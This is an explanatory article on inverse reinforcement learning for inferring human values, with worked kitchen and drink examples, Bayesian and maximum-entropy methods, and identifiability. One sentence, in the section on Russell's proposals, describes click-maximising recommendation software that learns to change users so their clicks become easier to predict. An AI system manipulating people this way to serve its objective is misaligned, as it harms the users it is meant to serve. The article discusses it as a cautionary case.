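# Inferring human values from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, and separating selfish from altruistic rewards

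## What inverse reinforcement learning is and why it was proposed for learning human values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from what someone does, the rewards that would make that behaviour sensible. The name also covers the methods for solving it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) supplied procedures for finding such rewards. Engineers later used IRL to fly remote-controlled helicopters and to predict taxi drivers' routes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, had the more ambitious aim of using IRL to learn those values. People find it hard to write down everything they value,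 but they act on much of it every day. If a machine could infer their values from their actions, they would not have to list them.

Behaviour may not carry that much information, especially when one person gives something up to help another, because generosity and self-interest can produce the same act.

### Reinforcement learning in a kitchen

The forward problem, the one that IRL inverts, needs only an everyday task to explain it. Ana comes home hungry. She can make onion soup, which takes work, or eat bread, which takes none. To describe her evening mathematically, researchers use a Markov decision process, a model with five parts:

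- **States** are the situations Ana can be in, such as having a whole onion, a chopped onion or a boiling pot.
- **Actions** are what she can do in each state: chop, boil, stir, serve, or give up and eat bread.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. Stirring usually leads to finished soup and occasionally to a burnt pot.
- **The reward function** gives a number to each situation or action, higher when Ana wants it more.
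- **The discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. For example, once an onion is chopped, who chopped it makes no difference to the soup.

Ana's policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field, defines the quantity that a good policy makes as large as possible on average. It is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with each one shrunk according to its delay:

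r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose that chopping, boiling and stirring each give Ana a reward of −1, serving the soup gives her 10, and eating bread gives her 3 immediately. If γ is 0.9 and nothing burns, the soup is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, which is more than the bread, so she should cook. If her tastes are the same but she is less patient, with a γ of 0.5, the soup is worth −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 1.25 = −0.5, so she should eat the bread.

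Someone who knows all five parts can calculate the best policy. In reinforcement learning, the learner does not know them and has to discover by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The term comes from experiments on animals, and Barto explains the common-sense idea that the tendency to repeat an action grows stronger when something satisfactory follows it. The reward scores what the learner did but does not show what would have been better, so the learner has to try alternatives.

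### Turning the problem round

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from rewards. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem formally. The observer has a Markov decision process except its reward function, along with either the person's policy or, more realistically, a set of trajectories, which are records of the states the person passed through and the actions they took. The observer must find the reward function that best explains the person's behaviour.

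Ana's evening is a small example of this inference. An observer sees her cook and knows that γ is 0.9, that each chore has a reward of −1 and that bread has a reward of 3, but doesn't know the reward of soup, x. Cooking beats bread only if 0.729x − 2.71 is greater than 3, so the observer can infer from one evening that x is greater than about 7.8.

The observer needed a good deal of prior knowledge to draw this inference, including an easily overlooked assumption about how Ana's rewards produce her actions, called a behavioural model. Here the observer assumed that she picks the better option. Ng and Russell made the same assumption when they defined their problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". If Ana cooks out of habit, or misjudges how long soup takes, the bound of 7.8 is unjustified.

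Economists were working on much the same problem before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace a separate tradition in econometrics, going back to the 1970s and 1980s, that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time. Both fields use Markov decision processes and have arrived at similar equations. The economists mostly wanted to predict how people would respond to a new tax or regulation, while the computer scientists had other aims.

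### Two motives, two standards of success

Rawat and Rust quote two reasons Ng and Russell gave for inverse reinforcement learning. The first was scientific. If reinforcement learning is a model of how humans and animals learn, the model needs a reward function, and nobody can directly observe the reward function of a foraging animal or a commuter. The second was the practical goal of building an "intelligent agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain".

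The practical motive for IRL was that people struggle to write reward functions by hand. Chess is one of the few easy cases, because a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw is enough. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might give +1 whenever the car closes the gap in speed with the traffic and −1 whenever it widens it. That rule leaves out the distances to the cars in front and behind, and the designer must weigh each addition against the rest. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, asks the reader to imagine deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. A skilled driver has settled such trade-offs without stating them, and IRL offers a way to infer them from recordings of the driving. In the helicopter work that first drew wide attention to the method, researchers inferred an expert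 pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and then used reinforcement learning to train a helicopter on the result.

These motives set different standards. An engineer can accept any reward function that makes the helicopter fly well. Arora and Doshi recommend judging a method by how much worse the learned policy performs than the expert's, with both scored by the true reward. By that measure, a method can have zero error even if its reward function is quite different from the pilot's, as long as the two lead to equally good flying. A psychologist who wants to know why the pilot flies that way needs the pilot's actual reward function. Learning what people value is like the psychologist's task, while many of IRL's best-known successes are on tasks like the engineer's.

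### Why not simply copy the actions?

In imitation learning, a machine learns the policy directly, without inferring rewards, by recording what people do in each situation and doing the same. This doesn't require assuming that the behaviour is good. Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward function instead because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Learning a reward function is important because it can transfer to a changed environment. If the onions are moved, a machine that has copied Ana's movements will still walk to the left-hand shelf and find it empty. A machine that has learned how much Ana wants soup, and how much she dislikes effort, can plan a new route. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the general point that even a slight change in how the environment responds to actions can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function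 stays the same.

There is good evidence that inferring preferences from behaviour is useful. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that researchers could not learn directly from past data what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then used those preferences to compute what people would buy at other tax rates. A team working with Google Maps data inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, and recommendations based on the inferred rewards improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

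Learning a reward does not guarantee this advantage, however. Rawat and Rust also report an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an imitation method, whose implicit reward had absorbed details of the original body and surroundings, failed completely. A second method separated the reward from those details, and with that reward the ant learned to crawl. So a learned reward should transfer if it captures the demonstrator's goal, but one that merely fits the recorded behaviour may do no better in a new setting than copying would.

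### Human behaviour as the source of information

Russell later gave the idea a much larger role. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" of AI in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. This model is flawed because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. Russell gives the example of software that selects content on social media. Its designers set it to maximise clicks, and it can learn to do so by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

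Russell proposes replacing the standard model with three principles, which also appear in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the "ultimate source of information" about them.

The third principle follows fairly naturally from the second, because an uncertain machine needs evidence and people cannot always say what they want, even when asked. Russell mentions a system that recommends medical treatments. Its designers cannot specify in advance the preferences of each patient, or of the relatives, doctors and taxpayers whom the decision also affects, so the system has to learn them as it goes. IRL is the obvious tool for this, although Russell's own framework, the assistance game, differs in letting the person and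 the machine respond to each other.

### Reward, preference, welfare and value

Russell's principles concern preferences, IRL produces rewards, and people who write about alignment often refer to values. Preferences, rewards, values and welfare are all different things.

A reward here is a number in a model. Barto counts any signal that scores behaviour as a reward, and the mathematics does not require it to represent pleasure.

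The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking of alternatives that takes in every consideration the person thinks relevant. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, denies that preference can be defined by either choice or expected advantage. Both points matter for IRL. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so Ana may pick up a rotten onion because she thinks it is fresh, without preferring rotten onions. If preferring something meant expecting to gain from it, nobody could prefer another person's good at their own expense. Altruism would then be impossible by definition, and it would be pointless to look for it in behaviour.

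Welfare is how well a person's life goes, which is distinct from what the person prefers. A father who skips dinner so that his daughter can eat gets what he prefers but goes hungry. Hausman also criticises attempts to define welfare by preferences.

A person's values are what they hold to be worth caring about, and they can judge some of their own preferences to be wrong by those values. In a 2020 research summary for DeepMind, Iason Gabriel lists several ways that preferences revealed through behaviour can mislead. They may be irrational, malicious or based on false information. They may also be "adaptive", as when people who live with poverty or discrimination lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. A machine that took these people's modest choices at face value would infer that they want little.

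IRL represents values as a reward function, which is a substantial simplification. At best, the inferred function captures the preferences that a person's behaviour expressed in the recorded situations. Treating those preferences as the person's values requires a further argument, and some critics doubt that anyone can supply it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the practice of treating preferences as the basic material of alignment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people hold preferences at several levels and over several time horizons, and partly form them while interacting with a machine, so a single snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. These criticisms are serious, but they mostly concern whether the correct reward function would be the right target. An earlier difficulty is whether behaviour can reveal that function at all.

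### Ana and Ben

Now suppose Ana shares the kitchen with Ben, and each has a pot. Ana stands near the onions and Ben stands far from them. Ana is holding an onion that she could put in her own soup, but she passes it to Ben, which saves him a long walk and delays her own meal. Does Ana's reward include Ben's welfare, or only her own?

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, put 300 people in nearly this position. In their online game, two chefs had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as they could. Each chef had a separate score and earned ten points per soup. The chef on the easier side could leave an onion on a shared counter for the other, but lost cooking time by doing so.

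A simple model makes the question about Ana precise. Her own reward is the part that concerns her own outcomes, and Ben has an own reward too. The weight on others, λ, is how much Ben's own reward counts in Ana's total:

Ana's total reward = Ana's own reward + λ × Ben's own reward

A positive λ means altruism, zero means selfishness, and a negative λ means malice. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) treats inferring quantities like λ as an IRL problem with several people.

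Suppose passing the onion lowers Ana's own reward by 2 and raises Ben's by 5. If λ is the weight she gives Ben's reward, passing is worth it to her only if 5λ is greater than 2, so an observer who trusts those figures will conclude that λ is greater than 0.4. But Ana might also pass the onion with a λ of zero, if she expects Ben to return the favour tomorrow with an onion worth more than 2 to her. If Ben were moving out in the morning, Ana would still pass the onion if she cared about him, but would keep it if she only wanted a favour in return. A machine cooking on her behalf that evening would need to know her motive to decide whether to pass the onion.

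## How a reward is computed from observed actions

An observer needs a procedure for estimating, from recorded actions, how much weight Ana puts on Ben's soup. Most IRL methods build on one of three approaches: Ng and Russell's condition for a policy to be optimal, maximum-entropy IRL, and Bayesian IRL. These approaches differ in how they model behaviour and in whether they produce one reward function or a probability distribution over many.

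### The Ng–Russell condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the person's whole policy and assumes that it is optimal. The task has finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state. Let a₁ stand for whatever action the person chooses in each state, so that it may mean "chop" in one state and "stir" in another. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action a,

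(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

- **R** is the unknown, a list with one reward for each state.
- **Pₐ₁** is a square table of transition probabilities for the chosen action. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that a₁ takes the person from state i to state j. **Pₐ** is the same table for the alternative.
- **γ** is the discount factor, and **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
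- The **exponent −1** means the inverse of a matrix, and **≥ 0** means that no entry in the resulting list is negative.

The condition takes two steps to derive. The value of a state, V, is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the states a₁ leads to, so V = R + γPₐ₁V, which gives V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R. The person has no reason to switch to another action, a, if a₁ leads to states at least as valuable on average, so that Pₐ₁V ≥ PₐV. The reward of the present state drops out of this comparison because the person collects it whichever action they take, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Substituting the formula for V into the inequality gives the condition.

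In a task with two states, the kitchen and the lounge, Ana always chooses to go to the kitchen next, though she could choose the lounge. With γ at 0.9, the inverse matrix has the rows (10, 0) and (9, 1), which are discounted counts of visits to the two rooms. If Ana starts in the kitchen, she stays there and makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits. If she starts in the lounge, she makes one visit there and nine discounted visits to the kitchen. Starting in the kitchen is therefore better by 10R(kitchen) − 9R(kitchen) − R(lounge), so the condition reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(lounge).

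Many rewards pass this test, including zero for both rooms, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among them. They preferred rewards that clearly separate the person's action from the next best one. They also preferred simple rewards, which, as The Gradient explains, means rewards that are zero in all but a few states. The resulting problem is to maximise

(the sum, over all states, of the margin by which a₁ beats the next best action) − c × (the sum of the absolute values of the rewards)

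while satisfying the optimality condition and keeping every reward between −Rₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ. The observer picks both the penalty c and the ceiling Rₘₐₓ. Without a ceiling the problem might have no solution, because doubling every reward would double every margin. Computers can solve it quickly by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

In the two-room example with a ceiling of 1, any penalty below 2 gives the kitchen a reward of 1 and the lounge a reward of −1, while any penalty above 2 gives both rooms zero. Ana's behaviour established only that the kitchen is at least as good as the lounge. The reward values came from the observer's choices of c and Rₘₐₓ.

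For some behaviour, the condition leaves no interesting explanation of the assumed kind. If Ana paced back and forth between the kitchen and the lounge for ever when she could have stayed put, one row would require R(kitchen) ≥ R(lounge) and the other would require the reverse, so the two rewards would have to be equal. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) separate such borderline cases from those in which some reward makes the person's policy strictly better than every alternative. The distinction matters when the observer must estimate the transition probabilities from data. In a borderline case, even the smallest estimation error can make the policy look unexplainable, and no finite number of observations is sure to be enough. For a strict case with n states and k actions, they prove that a number of observations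 growing roughly as n² log(nk) is enough for their method to find a reward under which the policy really is optimal.

For behaviour known only from recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell described the reward by features, which are measurable properties of a state such as a car's speed, and gave each feature a weight. Their algorithm starts with a randomly generated policy. It finds the weights under which the person's trajectories earn more reward than that policy by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison set and repeats. Later methods kept the features and weights but did not assume that the person always makes the best choice.

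### Tea and coffee

The assumption that people choose optimally fails in ordinary cases. Suppose someone picks tea on 80 per cent of mornings and coffee on the other 20 per cent, and nothing else depends on the choice. If this policy is optimal, the two drinks must have equal rewards, because an optimal chooser who liked tea even slightly more would never pick coffee. The observer would have to conclude that the person is indifferent, even though the 80–20 split suggests a preference for tea.

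A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. In a one-step choice the value is just the reward, so the ratio of the two probabilities is

0.8 / 0.2 = exp(β × (reward of tea − reward of coffee))

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives a reward gap of ln 4 / β. If β is 1, the gap is 1.39. If β is 2, meaning the person makes fewer mistakes, the same choices imply a gap of 0.69. The observer has to supply the value of β. The calculation also assumes that people choose in this way, which may not be true.

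The same arithmetic applies to Ana's choice between soup and bread, with the values of whole plans in place of immediate rewards. When soup had a reward of 10, cooking was worth 4.58 and bread 3. If Ana is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, and always finishes a soup she has started, she will cook on about 83 per cent of evenings. An observer who sees this and knows every other number can work backwards to the reward of soup, x. The log-odds of 83 to 17 are about 1.58, so 0.729x − 2.71 must exceed 3 by 1.58, which makes x 10. A single evening and an assumption of perfect choice gave only a lower bound of 7.8. Occasional bread evenings allow a more exact estimate because how often Ana makes the worse choice depends on how much worse it is.

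### Maximum-entropy IRL

Most tasks offer far more than two options. A driver crossing a city can choose from an enormous number of routes, and an observer will see few of them more than once. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by comparing the features of routes, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The total of each feature along a route is called its feature count. The observer averages these counts over the recorded trips and looks for a probability distribution over routes that gives the same averages.

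Many distributions have the right averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This choice adds no preference for particular routes beyond what the feature counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole routes:

probability of a route ∝ exp(θ · f)

Here f is the route's list of feature counts, θ is the list of reward weights, and θ · f is the route's total reward. β is set to 1 because scaling the weights has the same effect as changing β. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.72 times as likely.

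The computer finds the weights by gradient ascent, which means changing them repeatedly in the direction that most increases the probability of the recorded behaviour. That direction is

observed feature counts − expected feature counts

Suppose the only feature in the morning-drink example is "chose tea", with an observed count of 0.8 per morning. With a starting weight of zero, the model's expected count is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.3 and the weight should rise. At a weight of 0.3, the expected count is 0.57 and the gradient is 0.23. The steps get smaller until the weight reaches 1.39, where the expected count is 0.8 and the gradient is zero.

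For a longer task, each round of the calculation has four steps:

1. Start from the current weights, which give every state a reward.
2. Work backwards from the end of the task to find how valuable each action is, and from that the probability of each action.
3. Work forwards from the start to find how often a person with those probabilities would visit each state. This gives the expected feature counts.
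4. Subtract the expected counts from the observed ones, move the weights by a small multiple of the difference, and begin again.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles of travel over 12 weeks. They described the road network's more than 300,000 segments with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from the start and destination alone. On average, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one. Rawat and Rust mistakenly describe this as predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths correctly. The prediction matched at least 90 per cent of the route's length in 53 per cent of trips. Predicting the fastest route, without learning from the drivers' choices, scored 72 and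 43 per cent on the same two measures. The inferred preferences therefore improved the predictions, though travel time alone accounted for much of the drivers' behaviour.

The 2008 formula runs into trouble when actions have uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a traveller who can take a long, safe path or a short cut that may end badly. If the observer simply multiplies the formula by the chances of each outcome, a lucky trip down the short cut gets a high probability because its reward is high, as though the traveller could choose to be lucky. The model then expects people to take more risks than they do. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. It calculates values with two equations and gets the policy from a third:

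Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over all actions a

probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking an action and carrying on from there. V is a "soft" maximum of the Q values, slightly higher than the largest one. With a reward of 1.39 for tea and zero for coffee, V is ln(4 + 1) = 1.61, and the probability of tea is exp(1.39 − 1.61) = 0.8.

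Gleave and Toyer show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, matching feature counts in this way is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. The second description also makes sense when a neural network computes the reward, and researchers have used it to go well beyond hand-picked features. The maximum entropy argument no longer applies to neural network rewards, but the method still seems to work well in practice. The main drawback is that every change in the reward requires solving the whole planning problem again. Rawat and Rust describe how Guided Cost Learning (2016) reduced this computation by estimating the expected counts from sampled behaviour and only partly updating the policy between changes to the reward. The Google Maps route model had 360 million parameters.

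### Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL returns the same 1.39 whether the observer has watched ten mornings or a thousand. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an IRL problem usually contains too little information for one answer, and return a probability distribution over rewards instead. The observer starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible reward function before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' theorem then combines it with the record:

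probability of R given the behaviour ∝ (prior probability of R) × (probability of the behaviour if R is the reward)

The second factor is the product of the probabilities that a Boltzmann-rational model assigns to the observed choices. For example, suppose that β is 1 and that the reward for tea must exceed the reward for coffee by 0, 0.69, 1.39 or 2.20, which the observer at first thinks equally likely. These gaps correspond to picking tea 50, 67, 80 and 90 per cent of the time.

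| Reward gap | Before any observation | After 8 teas in 10 mornings | After 80 teas in 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 0.69 | 25% | 27% | 1% |
| 1.39 | 25% | 41% | 98% |
| 2.20 | 25% | 26% | 1% |

After ten mornings, the best single answer is more likely wrong than right, and a machine given only the number 1.39 could not determine this.

Real problems have far too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples. Their algorithm starts with a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a slightly different one. It tends to accept proposals that are more probable given the behaviour, and sometimes accepts less probable ones. Over a long run, it visits each region of possible rewards in proportion to its probability, so the visited rewards approximate the whole distribution.

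They also prove that if a machine must commit to one policy, it minimises its expected loss in value by following the best policy for the average of the sampled rewards. In that case it can ignore how widely the rewards are spread. The spread matters again if the machine can ask a question or wait for more evidence before it acts.

The observer can encode background knowledge in the prior. In a planning task, for example, the prior can favour rewards near zero in most states and high rewards in a few goal states. A method with no explicit prior may still contain an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the observer knows the full policy and takes it to be optimal, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards close to zero. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends this result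 to most of the IRL algorithms that existed by then.

In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The simulated people were deliberately imperfect. Some had stopped learning before they reached the best policy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes perfect choice, so it was likely to do badly on them. The Bayesian approach has been difficult to scale, and Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

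Ziebart and colleagues raise a different objection, to applying the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time. In a simple example, two roads leave a town and one later forks, giving three equally good routes to the destination. The action-by-action model used in Bayesian IRL splits drivers equally at the first junction, so the unforked road gets 50 per cent of them and the other two routes get 25 per cent each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this uneven split as a fault because they think equally rewarding routes should be equally likely. Their alternative, maximum-entropy IRL, gives each route a third. But this rule gives an odd result if the fork's two branches differ only in the last ten metres. Drivers would hardly count them as separate routes, yet the fork still raises the predicted traffic on that road from a half to two-thirds.

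### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models collect a different kind of behaviour. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such judgements they train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores. The usual training rule takes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be

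exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the score. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is also the Boltzmann rule for a person with two available actions, "choose A" and "choose B", and β set to 1. If 80 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap in scores is ln 4, or 1.39, exactly as for tea and coffee. Choosing an answer ends the task, so there are no later states to plan for, and the value of each action is simply its reward.

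Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. If the current scores give A a 70 per cent chance of winning and the rater picks A, the update raises A's score relative to the other option's in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. This is the observed count minus the expected count, the same gradient as in maximum-entropy IRL. Training a reward model on comparisons is therefore maximum-entropy IRL applied to one-step choices.

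Comparisons also place answers on one scale, even when nobody has compared them directly. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B and 80 per cent prefer B to C, the reward gaps add up to 2.77, and the model predicts that 94 per cent will prefer A to C. This prediction is testable, and it fails if people judge the two pairs by different standards.

Whoever designs the comparisons decides which options appear, while someone watching Ana sees only the choices her kitchen offers. Gleave and Toyer note that asking people for comparisons can therefore settle questions that demonstrations leave open, though it takes them more effort. Ana also drinks the tea she chooses, whereas a paid rater seldom has any use for the answer and may be following instructions about what counts as good. The inferred reward describes how the rater judges answers, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

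### The same equations in economics

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice derived the Boltzmann formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In their model, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the person always takes the action with the highest total payoff, but the observer can see only part of that payoff. The total payoff of action a in state s is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that only the person knows about, such as a sudden craving for coffee. The shocks vary from one occasion to the next, so the person's choices look random to the observer.

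If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail), the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q / σ), where σ measures the size of the shocks. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ. The equations for Q and V also match those of maximum causal entropy IRL. Daniel McFadden worked out the one-step case in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to sequences of decisions in 1987, more than twenty years before Ziebart and colleagues derived their version from entropy.

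The two accounts fit the tea drinker's choices equally well but differ on the coffee. On coffee mornings, the person got the worse drink if they were making a mistake, but the drink they preferred that day if they were responding to a shock. With β at 1 and a reward of zero for coffee, a machine that served tea every day would raise the error-prone person's average reward from 1.11 to 1.39. It would lower the other person's from 1.61 to 1.39, because that person would lose the coffee on the days they wanted it. The record of choices is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from it whether the machine was helping.

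Transport researchers use the same mathematics under a third name, recursive logit, to model drivers who choose one road at a time. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, confirm that recursive logit, dynamic discrete choice and maximum-entropy IRL share the same equations when their assumptions hold. They warn against treating the results as interchangeable, because a reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict what drivers will do after a toll or a road closure. Their review found that evidence from actual interventions of that kind was still limited.

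### Classification and regression

An early method in economics solved the full planning problem for every candidate reward, as maximum-entropy IRL does. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced a much simpler computation. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An observer can first estimate those probabilities from the data, without knowing any rewards, and then calculate the rewards.

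*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this into a general recipe. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, the observer must first supply a reference: an action, or a weighted mixture of actions, whose average reward in each state they know or are willing to fix. A common choice is to give "do nothing" a reward of zero. The procedure then has three steps:

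1. Train a classifier, a program that predicts a category, to predict the person's action from the state. Take the logarithm of each predicted probability, ln π(a | s).
2. Treat ln π(a | s), minus the reference reward for that state, as if it were a reward. Use repeated regressions to estimate Q(s, a), the total a person would collect by taking action a and following the reference from then on.
3. From each Q(s, a), subtract the average Q of the reference in the same state, and add the reference reward back. The result is the reward of action a in state s.

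The second step is trivial for the tea drinker because there are no future rewards to add up. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.22 and −1.61. If coffee is the reference with a reward of zero, tea gets −0.22 + 1.61 = 1.39. If the observer fixes the average of the two drinks at zero, tea gets 0.69 and coffee gets −0.69, so the gap between them is the same.

Each step is a routine task with good existing software, and the user need not solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward. In experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier procedure that depends on a single reference action and becomes unreliable when people rarely take that action.

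The paper also proves that the raw logarithms from the first step are themselves a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly, and that they rank any two policies just as the normalised reward would, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. If the environment changes, a wrong reference can lead to wrong predictions.

Under the Boltzmann model, some reward perfectly explains any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The calculation therefore produces a well-defined reward even when such a policy comes from habit or confusion, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that this need not be the reward the person actually has.

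## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the observer has the right behavioural model and has watched Ana long enough to know her policy. Many reward functions still fit what she does, and some of them describe someone with very different values from hers. Watching her longer in the same kitchen won't help, because all of these rewards predict the same behaviour there.

### Rewards that explain anything

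The simplest example is a reward of zero in every situation. No action is then better than any other, so every policy is optimal, including Ana's. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of experiments can rule this reward out, because an indifferent person may act exactly like someone who loves soup. They therefore require an algorithm to be right only about people who have preferences.

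In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch mention another empty explanation, in which the person gets a reward for whatever they did and zero for everything else. If Ana gets a reward of 1 for each choice she actually made, her policy is optimal because she wants to do what she does.

The Boltzmann-rational model rules out the zero reward for anyone who shows a preference. An indifferent person would pick tea on half of all mornings, so someone who picks it on 80 per cent of them cannot have a reward of zero for both drinks. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking that rewards are never identifiable. But the model still allows the other empty explanation, that Ana is rewarded for doing what she usually does. The logarithms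 of her action probabilities, which the classification method used as a provisional reward, amount to such a reward and fit her behaviour perfectly.

### Rescaling and potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to every state also makes no difference in a task that never ends. (If the task can end, a bonus for every step would give Ana a reason to dawdle.)

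For a Boltzmann-rational person, rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β, which the observer seldom knows. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, whereas other errors in the behavioural model can distort it more.

A less obvious change to the reward is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it because designers often give a learning machine extra rewards as hints, and some hints teach it the wrong behaviour. They showed that a designer can safely use the following rule:

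new reward = r(s, a, s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next one, and φ, the potential, assigns any number the designer chooses to each state. The additions cancel out. On entering a state, the person receives γφ(s′). On leaving it one step later, they lose φ(s′), and discounting makes that loss worth γφ(s′) too. Only −φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan. The potential must be zero in any state where the task ends, because the person never leaves it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than such additions, rescaling and shifting can make a different policy best in some environment.

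Potential shaping can change a reward function a great deal, as an example with three states shows. The onion is whole, the onion is chopped, or dinner is over. When the onion is whole, Ana can chop it or eat bread. When it is chopped, she can cook and eat soup, or eat bread. Eating either bread or soup ends the dinner, and γ is 0.9. The chopped-onion state has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of zero.

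| Action | Original reward | Addition | New reward | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the whole onion | −1 | +9 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Eat bread, leaving the onion whole | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cook and eat soup | 5 | −10 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Eat bread, leaving the onion chopped | 3 | −10 | −7 | 3 | −7 |

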